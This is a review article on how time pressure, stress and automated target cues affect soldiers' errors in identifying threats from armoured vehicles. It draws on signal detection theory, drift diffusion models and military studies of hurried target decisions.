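# Time Pressure, Stress and Automated Target Cues: Errors in Soldiers' Decisions about Military Targets

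## The observation task and how its errors are counted

Soldiers who watch a town from an armoured vehicle have to find possible threats, identify them, and then report them or open fire. They may overlook a man with a rocket launcher and be killed, or mistake a length of pipe for a launcher and kill a civilian. Military and psychological writers repeatedly claim that haste and stress make these errors more frequent and push people towards seeing what they already expect, and that people under these conditions rely more on software that marks possible targets. The evidence comes from psychology laboratories, vehicle simulators, trials with soldiers and official inquiries into real shootings. Few studies combine soldiers, a vehicle, time pressure and automated advice, so much depends on how far findings from one setting apply to another.

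The setting is common. In *Tanks in Cities?*, Johnstone and Jordan (2025) point out that armies have used tanks in cities in every war from the Second World War to Ukraine and Gaza. The two US Army captains complain that doctrine has not kept up, noting that the Army's 2024 manual for brigades in urban combat has two pages on armoured vehicles in the attack and one paragraph on building them into a defence.

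### What a crew does

The *observation task* is to watch an area for threats, decide what each object is, and report or engage it. In a closed vehicle, the commander and gunner do most of this through periscopes, sights and screens, and passengers may help if they have their own view.

American crew doctrine breaks the work into steps. The commander gives each crew member a sector to search. They first sweep it quickly for anything obvious, then scan it more slowly, and then, "if time permits", examine suspicious spots under magnification. Detection means noticing something of possible military significance, perhaps only a glint or a patch of disturbed earth. The crew member then tells the others where it is, usually by clock direction from the front of the vehicle. Identification means working out what it is, or at least whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral. Classification means ranking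 targets by danger, with a weapon that can destroy the vehicle and is about to fire ranked first. Confirmation is a last check by the gunner and commander after the fire command has begun and before the shot. If they cannot tell what the target is, the commander is supposed to keep watching until they can.

Two of these steps depend on the crew having enough time. The crew does the detailed search only when time permits, and an instruction to keep watching is hard to obey when the target may shoot first. A hurried crew can therefore skip the most careful parts of the procedure without anyone deciding to.

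Observing is harder from inside a vehicle. Crews depend on optics with a limited field of view, as Craven (2025) explains from a gunnery instructor's standpoint in *Enhancing Combat Effectiveness*, and they must keep switching between a wide view that covers ground and a narrow one that shows detail. As a rough illustration, suppose a crew member has a 90-degree sector and gives each view one second. A sight that takes in 8 degrees needs 12 views to cover the sector, and one that takes in 2 degrees needs 45. If someone appears at a window for three seconds, they will be in the crew member's sight at some point about one time in three with the wide view, and less than one time in ten with the narrow view.

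Opening the hatch would help crews see, but they are safe only inside, and snipers exploit any exposure, as Defense Update's *Improving Visibility in “Buttoned Up” Tanks* notes. The U.S. Army's *Light Infantry and Armored Vehicle Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures*, an appendix to its 2002 manual on urban combat, warns that gunners may not easily identify targets unless the commander opens the hatch under fire or infantry outside direct them. Smoke and dust easily obscure the vision blocks, the thick glass windows through which crews look out. Thermal sights, which form an image from heat, partly make up for this because they work through smoke and darkness. Craven says infrared cameras let crews tell combatants from non-combatants, but this seems overstated, because a heat image may show that a person is carrying something long but not whose side the person is on.

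Targets can be hard to make out even at short range. According to an American after-action report reproduced by StrategyPage (2024), most urban engagements took place at under 200 metres, a range for which crews had never trained. Another chapter of the Army manual, in the copy held by The Black Vault, states that smoke, dust and the shadows of tall buildings leave even close targets indistinct.

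Insurgents also deliberately look like everyone else, as Vowels (2010) stresses in *Asymmetric Attention*, a review for the US Army Research Institute. Soldiers back from deployment told the institute that the amount of irrelevant detail, from rubbish along a patrol route to the crowd in a market, made threats extremely difficult to pick out. Mounted patrols are at a further disadvantage because a vehicle passes the relevant cue sooner than a soldier on foot does. Most of what a crew looks at on most days is harmless.

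### What an automated cue adds

An *automated cue* is a mark, label, sound or vibration that a machine uses to indicate a possible target. Many such cues come from *aided target recognition*, software that detects or classifies possible targets in sensor images and leaves the decision to a person. Armies have begun to install it in vehicles. A cue can shorten the search considerably, because the gunner no longer has to sweep the whole sector to find the right window. It may help much less in deciding later whether the person in the window is hostile.

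In *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation*, De Maio and Becker (1994) describe an early system for scout helicopters. Its more capable version sorted the targets it found into tanks, trucks, personnel carriers and air-defence units. It labelled both an American M1 and a Soviet-built T-72 "tank", which was the correct type but did not indicate allegiance. Electronic devices that interrogate a target have a related limit. A reply can establish that a vehicle is friendly, but a missing reply leaves it unknown, because a friendly vehicle may have no working transponder and a civilian car never had one.

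A box that the software draws around a man on a balcony may mean "person", "person with an object" or "weapon", and the gunner may take it to mean "enemy". The software may be right that the man is a person while the gunner is wrong that he is an enemy. In a town with policemen and shop guards, even an armed man may not be hostile. Greitzer and Andrews (2008), in *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification*, use the military term *combat identification* for the whole process of characterising a detected object as friendly, enemy or neutral. They include knowledge of the situation and the rules of engagement in that process, and an image contains neither.

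### Misses, false alarms and what lies behind them

A yes-or-no question such as "Is this person a threat?" has four possible outcomes. The observer can report a real threat (a *hit*), fail to report a real threat (a *miss*), report a harmless person as a threat (a *false alarm*), or correctly not report a harmless person. The rates of all four outcomes follow from the share of threats reported, H, and the share of harmless people reported as threats, F. The share of threats missed is 1 − H, and the share of harmless people correctly not reported is 1 − F.

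Those two numbers depend both on how well the observer tells threats from non-threats and on how much evidence the observer requires before saying "threat". Signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s, separates these two factors. It assumes that each look yields some amount of evidence for a threat, and that the amount varies from look to look because eyes, sights and light are noisy. Real threats yield more evidence on average, but the ranges for threats and non-threats overlap. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in units of the noise. The observer says "threat" whenever the evidence passes a threshold, called the *criterion* and written c. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, this means an error need not be a guess. On some looks, a pipe can produce as strong an impression of a rifle as a rifle would.

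The formulas are short:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A criterion of zero means that the observer favours neither answer. Observers with a negative criterion are more inclined to say "threat", and those with a positive criterion are less inclined to say it.

A gunner with time to look might report 84% of armed people and 16% of unarmed ones as threats. Then d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2, and c = −½(1 − 1) = 0. If hurrying only makes the same gunner readier to report a threat, hits might rise to 93% and false alarms to 31%. The z values are then 1.5 and −0.5. The gunner still distinguishes armed from unarmed people equally well, so d′ remains 2, but c falls to −0.5 because the gunner needs less evidence to report a threat.

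Suppose instead that the hurry also makes the evidence less clear, because the gunner's glimpse is too short to make out the object. The gunner might then report 86% of armed people and 46% of unarmed ones. The z values become 1.1 and −0.1, so d′ = 1.2 and c = −0.5.

| Invented gunner | Armed people reported | Unarmed people reported | d′ | c | Correct, if half are armed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
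| Unhurried | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 | 84% |
| Hurried, readier to say "threat" | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 | 81% |
| Hurried, slower to say "threat" | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | +0.5 | 81% |
| Hurried, readier and less sensitive | 86% | 46% | 1.2 | −0.5 | 70% |

The gunner in the bottom row finds slightly more of the armed people than the unhurried gunner does, so a study that counted only threats found would report that haste did no harm. The gunners in the two middle rows have the same percentage correct, but one endangers civilians and the other endangers the crew. A claim that haste "raises error rates" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which errors increased and whether the observer became worse at telling threats from non-threats or required less evidence before reporting a threat. This distinction affects the choice of remedy, because better sights or a longer look can restore sensitivity,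 whereas orders, training and expectations move the criterion.

The simple formulas assume that the evidence is equally noisy for threats and non-threats. They can't be used when an observer makes no errors of one kind, because z has no value at 0% or 100%. They also require a reliable record of which objects were threats, which a patrol seldom has. Vowels gives the example of soldiers who miss a roadside bomb that fails to go off, and who will remember the day as one on which nothing happened. He also expects soldiers who have just been through an explosion to overestimate the chance of another and raise more false alarms for a while, which would be a shift of criterion.

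Machines also have a sensitivity and a criterion, and engineers choose the criterion. De Maio and Becker designed their simulated aids to give more false alarms when they detected more targets. They set the more sensitive aid, which combined radar with infrared, to produce an average of 0.6 false alarms per scan when it detected 60% of targets and 4.5 when it detected 90%. For the infrared-only aid, the figures were 3.6 and 19.8. The objects that this aid could mistake for vehicles included rocks, a cow and dead trees.

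### Why most flags are wrong when threats are rare

Most of a good aid's flags can be wrong when few people are armed. Suppose 1,000 people pass through a vehicle's sector and 5 of them are armed. If the aid flags 90% of the armed people and 5% of the rest, it will flag on average 4.5 armed people and about 50 unarmed ones, so only about 8% of its flags will be right.

The aid wrongly flags only a small share of unarmed people, but they outnumber the armed by 199 to 1, so it still produces many false alarms. It does so even though its sensitivity is high, with a d′ of about 2.9 compared with 2 for the unhurried gunner. On a test range where half of the people carry weapons, about 95% of the same aid's flags would be right. A crew that learned to trust it there would trust it too much on the street.

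A flag raises the chance that a person has a weapon from 0.5% to about 8%, multiplying it by about 17. This is a strong reason to look more closely at the person, but nowhere near enough to justify shooting. If a person is not flagged, the chance falls by a factor of between nine and ten, to about one in 1,900.

If the unhurried gunner examines all 54 or so flagged people and judges independently of the machine, about 4 armed and 8 unarmed people will remain under suspicion, so one suspicion in three is correct. With the hurried gunner (d′ = 1.2), about 4 armed and 23 unarmed people will remain, so one suspicion in seven is correct. The assumption of independence is optimistic, because the gunner is often looking at the same poor image that misled the software.

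How cautious should an observer be, then? The best criterion, as Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, sets out, depends on how rare the signal is and on what each error costs. Measured from the neutral point, it is

c = (1/d′) × ln [(odds against a threat) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)]

where each cost is the difference in value between the wrong answer and the right one. With odds of 199 to 1 and equal costs, an observer with a d′ of 2 should set c at about 2.6. Such an observer would be right nearly always and would overlook 95% of the armed people. The neutral criterion becomes the best one only if a miss costs 199 times as much as a false alarm. Rarity pulls towards caution and the cost of a miss pulls the other way, a conflict that Landy describes for airport baggage screeners and for radiologists. A vehicle crew has it worse, because a screener's false alarm leads to a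 second search of a suitcase and a gunner's may lead to a death. The answer also changes with the response: a criterion low enough for "look again" is far too low for "fire".

### Haste, stress and bias

Writers often fail to distinguish time pressure, workload and stress as causes of error. *Time pressure* means having less time than an unhurried decision would take, whether because of a deadline, a short view or the pace of events. *Workload* is how much attention a person's tasks demand at once. *Operator stress* is the bodily and mental response to threat, fatigue, noise or overload. Time pressure is one possible cause of stress, and Greitzer and Andrews discuss it as such, alongside noise and lost sleep. But the three don't always occur together. A gunner with one window to watch and two seconds to judge it has little time but a light workload. A commander handling two radios, a map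 and a screen may be overloaded without a deadline, and a crew sitting out a mortar attack may be terrified with nothing to decide. A student pressing keys against a countdown in a quiet room is under time pressure but perhaps hardly stressed, so the student's results are weak evidence about the effects of fear.

*Confirmation bias* means seeking, or giving extra weight to, evidence for what one already believes. Greitzer and Andrews give the example of a pilot who has heard that only the enemy is north of a river, and who may fire too early at the first thing that appears there. They believe that the stress of combat makes such biases worse. If the briefing was sound, the pilot should need somewhat less evidence north of the river, as the formula for the best criterion implies. The expectation becomes a bias when the pilot stops looking for signs of a friendly unit, or sees them and explains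 them away.

*Automation bias* means following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert, when other evidence was available. A gunner who fires at a wrongly marked man while the sight plainly shows a walking stick has made this error. If the gunner had only the mark to go on, the fault lies with the equipment or with whoever allowed firing on a mark alone. The two biases differ in whether the wrong idea starts in the person's own belief or in the machine's signal, but one can lead to the other. A gunner may believe a false mark and then search the image for whatever supports that belief.

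People also err in the opposite direction, by rejecting a machine's advice when following it would give better results. This is called *algorithm aversion*. The neutral term for how far decisions follow the machine, justified or not, is *dependence on the aid*. It takes two forms. *Compliance* is acting when the aid signals, and *reliance* is holding back when it is silent. In the rare-threat example, reliance is much better justified than compliance, because only 8% of the aid's flags are correct, while only one in 1,900 of its silences is wrong. A crew tired of false flags may start to ignore the aid altogether, and would then also lose the more trustworthy information that its silences provide.

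## Theory: why haste should change errors and dependence on a machine

Signal detection theory describes how an observer judges what they have seen, but it leaves out how long they looked, which is what haste changes. *Evidence accumulation models*, which psychologists have developed since the 1970s, include that time. They give reason to expect that a hurried gunner will make more errors than an unhurried one and be swayed more by a briefing or a mark on the screen.

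### How evidence builds up to a decision

In the best-known version, the drift diffusion model, an observer takes in evidence in many small samples (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022, *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making*). Each sample moves a running total a little towards "threat" or "no threat". On average the total moves towards the correct answer, at a speed called the *drift*. But poor light, a shaking sight and lapses of attention add *noise*, so the total wanders and may head the wrong way for a while. The observer decides when the total reaches one of two *thresholds*, one for each answer. Taking in the object and making the response together typically add 0.1 to 0.5 seconds in laboratory tasks.

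The drift is fast when the object is easy to make out and the observer is attending to it. Decisions are slow but accurate when the thresholds are far apart, because a few misleading samples have time to average out. The total can also start closer to one threshold than the other. An observer who expects a threat starts closer to the "threat" threshold and needs less evidence to reach it.

Under time pressure, people bring the thresholds closer together. Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, reviewed studies that fitted these models to simulated air traffic control, ship surveillance, driving and the reading of medical images. In every study that raised time pressure, people lowered their thresholds, whether researchers set a tighter deadline, showed more objects per minute or asked for speed. The models also fitted decisions that took 2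 to 10 seconds on average. This is encouraging because a gunner may have several seconds to decide, while psychologists built the models on laboratory tasks that usually take under a second and a half.

Lowering the thresholds can be reasonable, because a gunner who waits to be certain may be killed before deciding. But it also leads to more errors, and the model quantifies that increase.

### The price of a lower threshold

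Call the drift v and the noise s, and place the thresholds at a distance b on either side of the midpoint. For an observer who starts at the midpoint, the share of wrong decisions is

error = 1 / (1 + e^(2vb/s²))

Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give the general formula for an observer who starts somewhere else. If x is the distance of the start from the midpoint, positive towards the right answer and negative towards the wrong one, then

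error = (e^(−2vx/s²) − e^(−2vb/s²)) / (e^(2vb/s²) − e^(−2vb/s²))

The table illustrates these formulas with an invented gunner whose drift and noise are both 1. The gunner sets the thresholds at ±1 when unhurried and at ±0.5 when hurried. A briefing or a mark on the screen may shift the start by 0.3 towards "threat", which is towards the wrong answer if the person is harmless (x = −0.3) and the right one if the person is armed (x = +0.3).

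| Thresholds | Start | Harmless people called "threat" | Threats missed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1, unhurried | Midpoint | 12% | 12% | 2.4 | 0 |
| ±1, unhurried | 0.3 towards "threat" | 23% | 6% | 2.3 | −0.4 |
| ±0.5, hurried | Midpoint | 27% | 27% | 1.2 | 0 |
| ±0.5, hurried | 0.3 towards "threat" | 62% | 8% | 1.1 | −0.9 |

The same shift adds 11 percentage points to the unhurried gunner's false alarm rate and 35 points to the hurried gunner's, because a shift of 0.3 covers less than a third of the distance to a threshold at 1 but more than half of the distance to a threshold at 0.5. The briefing has more effect on the hurried gunner, even if that gunner believes it no more strongly, since there is less evidence to weigh against it.

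Sensitivity (d′) falls by half between the first row and the third because the gunner uses less of the information in the image, which is equally clear in both cases. So a loss of sensitivity under haste does not prove that anyone saw less clearly, and an order to take longer could restore it. The gunner does gain speed, since halving the thresholds cuts the average decision time from 0.76 to 0.23 units.

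Whether the shift is a bias depends on how many of the people the gunner judges are armed. In this example, a start of 0.3 towards "threat" is right if 65% of them are. Total errors then stay at 12% or 27%, the same as with a start at the midpoint, and the hurried gunner's average decision time drops further, from 0.23 to 0.14. Boag and colleagues cite a medical study whose participants shifted their start when they received a cue that was right 65% of the time. In the earlier example, however, only 8% of flagged people on the street were armed. Starting nearer to "threat" would be justified there, even for a flagged person, only if a miss were more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

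### Where a belief or a cue acts

So far the belief has acted before the first sample comes in, but it may instead change how much the samples count. Suppose that a gunner who expects an enemy discounts signs that a man is harmless, so that the drift for harmless people falls from 1 to 0.7 while the starting point stays at the midpoint. False alarms then rise from 12% to 20% for an unhurried gunner and from 27% to 33% for a hurried one. The belief adds 8 percentage points without haste and 6 with it, so haste does not strengthen its effect.

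This bears directly on the claim that haste strengthens confirmation bias. Giving extra weight to evidence for what one believes is a change in the drift. An expectation held before looking is a change in the start, and only there does the model imply a much larger effect under haste. A hurried crew could therefore make many more errors in the direction of its briefing without being any more biased in how it weighs what it sees. (The definition of confirmation bias also covers the choice of where to look, which this simple model leaves out.)

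A machine's advice can also affect the drift. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen, using a task in which people judge whether two aircraft are on course for a conflict. In *excitation*, the advice adds evidence for the recommended answer. In *inhibition*, it slows the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer. People relied largely on inhibition when the machine was no better than they were, and began to use excitation when it was more reliable.

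Inhibition still requires the person to gather evidence before acting, which makes it seem the safer of the two, but it also slows disagreement with the aid. Boag and colleagues warn that disagreement may become too slow when time is short. A gunner who needs four seconds to overrule a false mark will not do so in a three-second view. An observer would record dependence on the aid, although the gunner would have rejected its advice given another second.

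### Rival accounts of stress

Having less time directly lowers thresholds, and any stress that a deadline causes may impair people further. In his literature review for NASA, *Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance*, Staal (2004) notes that researchers rarely manage to separate these direct and indirect effects. Researchers also disagree about how stress affects thinking, and their accounts lead to different expectations about cues.

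The most widely accepted account is that stress narrows attention. It goes back largely to a 1959 article by the psychologist Easterbrook. People under stress take in fewer cues, keeping those that seem most important, conspicuous or threatening. In experiments from 1954 that Staal describes, people under threat of electric shock recalled the main features of a story better than its details. Whether narrowing helps or harms depends on whether the lost details are relevant.

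A bright box around a man on a balcony is conspicuous and suggests danger. If stress narrows a gunner's attention, the gunner should look at the box sooner and at the rest of the street less, and so act on the software's marks more often and miss more of the threats it has not marked. But the same gunner could fail to notice a small symbol at the edge of the display. Narrowed attention is therefore a reason to expect more dependence on prominent cues, but not on machines in general.

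A 1986 experiment by Rothstein, described by Yates, Klatzky and Young (1995) in *Cognitive Performance Under Stress*, also supports this. Students learned to predict a number from the heights of two bars, and under a six-second deadline they weighted the bars less evenly than before. Haste should likewise increase the influence of the machine's mark if a crew already gives it most weight, and reduce it if the crew relies mostly on its own view of the man's hands. Yates and colleagues caution that these students, as is usual in the laboratory, risked little more than embarrassment if they failed.

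Another account is that stress impairs *working memory*, the small store in which people hold and combine information for a few seconds. A meta-analysis of experiments found that acute stress impaired working memory, flexible switching between tasks and the ability to ignore distractions, but improved the ability to hold back a habitual response. In a commentary, *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, Dang (2017) argues that the meta-analysts sorted the tasks wrongly, which would undermine the contrast between ignoring distractions and holding back a habitual response. Shields (2017), one of the meta-analysts, replies in *Response* that the sorting was based on earlier research. The finding on flexibility is also uncertain, because a later paper, *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching*, found that stress briefly improved it.

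If stress impairs working memory, a crew member will find it harder to keep in mind facts that the mark on the screen leaves out, such as that a friendly patrol is due, that the software has been mistaking tripods for weapons all morning, or that the rules require a hostile act. The mark stays visible while the crew member forgets these facts, so dependence on it should rise. But if stress makes people better at holding back habitual responses, a stressed gunner might be slower to fire on a mark, even while believing it.

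On a third view, people actively shift their limited effort to whatever they regard as the main task, and so do worse at other tasks. In the ship surveillance studies that Boag and colleagues review, tighter deadlines made people process ships faster but respond more slowly to a side task. The extra effort only partly made up for the lost time, because it did less to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The psychologist Gaillard, whose work Staal summarises, found that trying harder can sustain performance briefly before strain and fatigue set in, so a short experiment may miss the decline.

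Under this theory, the effect of haste on the use of cues depends on which task the crew puts first. If the crew treats checking the aid against the thermal sight as a side task, it will drop the checks when rushed and follow the aid. But the crew will ignore the aid if it appears on a second screen and using it is the side task. Because the theory can explain either result, Staal reports the objection that resource theories of this kind can't be falsified. Researchers can test them only by establishing beforehand which task the crew puts first.

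Studies of experienced people at work give the most favourable prediction for hurried soldiers. The psychologist Gary Klein argued from interviews with fire commanders that they usually recognise a situation as typical and act on the first workable response that comes to mind, rather than comparing options. Recognition is fast, so haste should harm it little, and an experienced crew should need the aid less. In the accumulation model, experience would appear as a faster drift, and Boag and colleagues report that experts reading medical images gathered evidence more efficiently than novices. If the invented gunner's drift doubles to 2, the gunner errs 12% of the time at the hurried thresholds of ±0.5, the same rate as the less experienced gunner without hurrying.

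Experience protects less well against a wrong expectation. With the start shifted by 0.3, this expert would still call 44% of harmless people threats. Experts also cannot recognise situations they have seldom met, such as an ambush in an unfamiliar town. *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, another NASA review, concludes that stress can impair the skilled performance of pilots and other experts, and that emergencies call for procedures pilots rarely practise.

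### When following the machine is justified

Relying on the aid under time pressure can be the right thing to do, and need not be a symptom of impairment. Suppose an aid and an operator each answer "threat" or "no threat". The aid is right 85% of the time whichever answer it gives, and their errors are independent, so a case that misleads one is no more likely to mislead the other.

If an unhurried operator is right 90% of the time and the aid is right 85% of the time, the aid alone is right in 8.5% of cases (0.10 × 0.85) and the operator alone in 13.5% (0.90 × 0.15). They disagree in 22% of cases, and the aid is right in about 39% of those (8.5 ÷ 22), so the operator should usually overrule it. If haste cuts the operator's accuracy to 70%, the two percentages become 25.5% and 10.5%, and the aid is right in about 71% of disagreements. The operator should then usually accept the aid's answer,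 even though the aid is no more accurate than before.

For an aid with accuracy A and an operator with accuracy P, the general formula is

chance that the aid is right in a disagreement = A(1 − P) / [A(1 − P) + (1 − A)P]

which exceeds one half whenever A is greater than P. The test for justified dependence is therefore whether the aid is more accurate than this operator would be alone, on this kind of case and in the time available. A hurried operator who passes the test and always follows the aid will still accept wrong advice in 15% of cases, and in 10.5% will give up a correct answer to do so. A researcher who counts only those cases will diagnose automation bias in someone who has raised their accuracy from 70% to 85%.

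The accumulation model leads to the same conclusion. If threats and non-threats are equally common, thresholds at ±0.5 mean that the invented gunner decides once 73% sure. A cue from an aid that is right 85% of the time is enough to reach that level before the gunner has looked. An unhurried gunner still has to look, because the cue alone falls short of the 88% certainty that gunner waits for.

Operators can do better than always following or always overruling the advice if they have some sense of when it is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats this as a separate signal detection problem, in which the operator has a sensitivity to bad advice and a criterion for accepting advice. Suppose that, when operator and machine disagree, the operator accepts 60% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice. With the accuracies used above, the unhurried operator is then right in 91% of cases and the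 hurried one in 82%. If both become more willing to accept advice but no better at judging it, so that they accept 90% of correct advice and 69% of wrong advice, the unhurried operator's accuracy falls to 88% and the hurried operator's rises to 86%.

Checking also takes time. Warden, Wickens and colleagues, in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use a standard equation for searching through similar objects one by one. The total time is a fixed amount for confirming the target and responding, plus the time per object multiplied by half the number of objects. A perfect cue reduces the search to a single object. In one of their experiments it cut the total from 10 seconds to 5, of which 4.6 seconds were the fixed part. With such a cue, almost the only time left to save is the time spent confirming the target. A hurried gunner with a good cue will therefore be tempted to skip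 confirmation, even though it would reveal when the cue is wrong.

Whether it is sensible to skip a check depends on the check's value. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models of monitoring in which people choose what to look at by weighing the information's expected value against the time and effort needed to get it. Haste makes each check harder to justify, because two seconds spent on one window leave less time for the others. But a check before firing can save a human life, which is no less valuable when time is short.

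### What breaks the independence assumption

As in the street example, the same poor image can mislead both operator and aid, and Warden and colleagues name lighting and cluttered scenes among the causes of errors in machine vision. If the errors of the aid and the hurried operator were independent, both would be wrong in 4.5% of cases. Suppose that hard images raise this to 10% while each keeps the same overall accuracy. When the two disagree, the aid is now right 80% of the time, so the advice to give way still holds. But when they agree, they are right 87% of the time rather than 93%, so a crew that takes the mark as a second opinion will be surer than it should be.

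A mark that appears before the gunner has formed a view can also do harm by shifting the starting point of the gunner's own decision, so that any agreement with the mark is partly caused by it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, point out that moving halfway from one's own estimate towards someone else's is generally rational if the advice is independent of that estimate. Measuring how far a person moves towards advice requires that the person made an estimate first, and a gunner who sees the mark and the man together has had no chance to make one.

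When threats are rare, an aid is also more trustworthy when it doesn't flag someone than when it does, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show this. In the street example, the aid was right about 95% of the time overall and the unhurried gunner 84%, so the simple test favours the aid. Yet when the aid flags a person whom the gunner judges harmless, the flag is right less than 2% of the time. Operators therefore need to apply the test separately to people the aid flags and people it doesn't.

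They also have to apply it without knowing the numbers, relying on their impressions of the machine and of themselves. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which people followed automation when they trusted it more than their own judgement. Haste could therefore raise dependence by lowering a crew's confidence even if its accuracy held up, or leave dependence unchanged if the crew did not notice that its accuracy had fallen.

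### Predictions that experiments can test

Researchers can separate the effects of stress from those of time pressure by frightening people but letting them look as long as they like. If lower thresholds cause the errors, accuracy should return once people take the time. Errors that persist would point to narrowed attention or impaired memory. Setting a tight deadline in a calm room is much easier, which is one reason most of the evidence concerns deadlines.

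Researchers can test how an expectation or a mark affects decisions by making some of these cues wrong and comparing hurried with unhurried decisions. If a cue shifts the starting point of a decision, its effect should grow steeply under haste and be strongest in the fastest decisions. If it changes how people weigh evidence, its effect should be about as large without haste and should persist in slow decisions. The experiment has to record response times as well as errors, because error counts alone can't distinguish these two explanations.

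If stress narrows attention, a box at the centre of the view should influence decisions more and a symbol at the edge less. People should also miss more unmarked threats, an effect that an experiment with only marked threats can't detect. According to the recognition account, experienced crews should keep their advantage under time pressure in familiar scenes, but the advantage should shrink in unfamiliar ones.

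Testing whether dependence is justified requires two aids, one more accurate than the hurried operator and one less accurate. Under a deadline, a sensible operator should rely more on the better aid but not on the worse one, whereas someone who is saving effort will rely more on both. To distinguish the two, researchers must measure how accurate the same people are without an aid under the same deadline. They must also keep each aid the same with and without the deadline. *Transparent systems, opaque results* lists four things known to affect dependence, which are how reliable the aid is, how hard its problem is, how well people can understand what it is doing, and whether it only describes the situation or also recommends an action. If the deadline is introduced along with a different display or harder images, researchers can't tell whether haste caused a change in dependence.

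## Experiments on hurried target decisions without a machine

Hurried people shoot the wrong person even when no machine misleads them, and there are three possible reasons. They may gather too little evidence to tell a friend from an enemy. They may lower their criterion and fire on evidence they would normally find too weak. Or they may recognise the friend correctly, but too late to stop themselves squeezing the trigger. The accumulation model can explain the first two errors, but its simple form cannot explain the third, because in that form no movement begins until the decision is complete.

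These explanations predict different errors. Too little evidence should increase both misses and false alarms, whereas a lower criterion should increase false alarms and reduce misses. Failed stops should increase false alarms without changing misses, and they should be most common among people who are slow to cancel a movement in other tasks. A longer look or stricter orders would do little to help soldiers whose fingers move before they finish deciding.

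### Shorter views

The most direct test of viewing time was *Friend/foe Identification Accuracy And Shooting Performance* (Burke, 2007), which put cadets from a US officer training programme in a shooting simulator. Three figures popped up at once in a projected town and stayed for 1, 3, 5 or 7 seconds. Green figures were friends and black ones were enemies. Half the trials had one enemy and the rest had none. The cadets also had to check pictures from a simulated drone for targets. On one of two days they first spent 30 minutes on a demanding video game, and on the other they watched a replay of one.

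Shorter viewing times greatly reduced the share of enemies the cadets hit, and the effect was clear even with only about ten cadets in the analysis. Neither the drone task nor the earlier game made a reliable difference. However, Burke thought that one second was too short for anyone to do the task properly. An enemy also counted only if the cadet both identified and hit it, so a cadet who missed one may have overlooked it, taken it for a friend, or still been bringing the weapon round. Burke's accuracy score leaves out how many friends the cadets shot, so the experiment cannot show whether time pressure affected false alarms.

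Burke's other experiment kept the viewing time at three seconds and varied the load on memory instead. Students looked for a silhouette marked with an AK-47 among others marked with an M-16. Meanwhile, they listened for combinations of battalion numbers and compass directions, of which they had to remember none, two or four. The load had no reliable effect on their shooting. They did worse on the memory task with four combinations than with two, and worse when an enemy was on the screen. Burke suggests that they may have neglected the memory task to protect their shooting, as the theory of limited effort would predict. Neglecting a side task cannot make up for a view of the target that has already ended.

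A US Army study found that time pressure had a much smaller effect. Zimmerman, Mueller and colleagues (2011), in *Improving Soldier Threat Detection Skills in the Operational Environment*, had 47 soldiers search photographs for likely threats and click on them, with at most ten clicks per photograph. In the hurried condition, the soldiers also had only ten seconds and could click no more than once a second, according to *Improving Visual Threat Detection* (Zimmerman, Leins and colleagues, 2013). The soldiers found an average of 2.14 threats under the time limit and 2.32 without it, a drop of about 8%.

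The drop is a tenth of a standard deviation and barely statistically significant. The significance test seems to have treated about 1,400 viewings by 47 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The "threats" were places that other soldiers had marked earlier, so the score measures agreement with those soldiers. It also doesn't count clicks on harmless things, which may have been numerous. When the same participants had to spot what had changed between two versions of a photograph, they got 281 of 355 answers wrong.

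The time limits may explain why Burke's effect was so much larger. Ten seconds is not very short for finding two threats in a photograph. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, people compared pairs of faces under limits of 8, 6, 4 and 2 seconds. They answered hardly any faster at 6 seconds than at 8, but clearly faster at 4 and faster still at 2, so the two longer limits evidently put little pressure on them. When a limit does hurry people, they consistently trade accuracy for speed in tasks from X-ray screening to searching for letters, according to the review of earlier work in *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior*.

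### What experience changes

In the Army photograph study, the time limit impaired less experienced soldiers more, and accuracy under pressure rose slightly with the number of deployments. This fits the recognition account of expertise. But Zimmerman and colleagues call the effect small, give no figures for it and ask for more research. They compared junior soldiers with sergeants and officers, who were on average six years older and had been selected for promotion, so age or selection, rather than experience, may explain the difference. All the soldiers also had the same ten-second limit, which put novices under more pressure if they search more slowly. Some of the visual search studies avoid this problem by basing each person's limit on their unhurried speed.

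Experience made no difference in two other exercises with the same soldiers. In one, they watched for a faintly outlined dot that appeared briefly among 75 jittering dots laid over a photograph. Both veterans and novices did better when the dot appeared where a threat was likely. In the other, veterans were no better than novices at spotting changes between photographs.

Interviews showed a clearer difference between novices and soldiers who had deployed. Novices listed rubbish heaps and tinted windows, or said that someone looked suspicious, whereas the experienced soldiers explained when such things would matter. In interviews for *Determining the Requisite Components of Visual Threat Detection to Improve Operational Performance* (Zimmerman, Mueller and colleagues, 2014), soldiers discussed a photograph of a checkpoint. One worried about a man whose hands he couldn't see. Another noticed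 the same man but thought he might be harmless because the guards near him were standing at ease. Such knowledge might speed up a decision, since the guards' posture can help a soldier judge the man even when his hands are hidden. But a hurried soldier might equally fail to use it, because he would have to look at the guards as well as the man.

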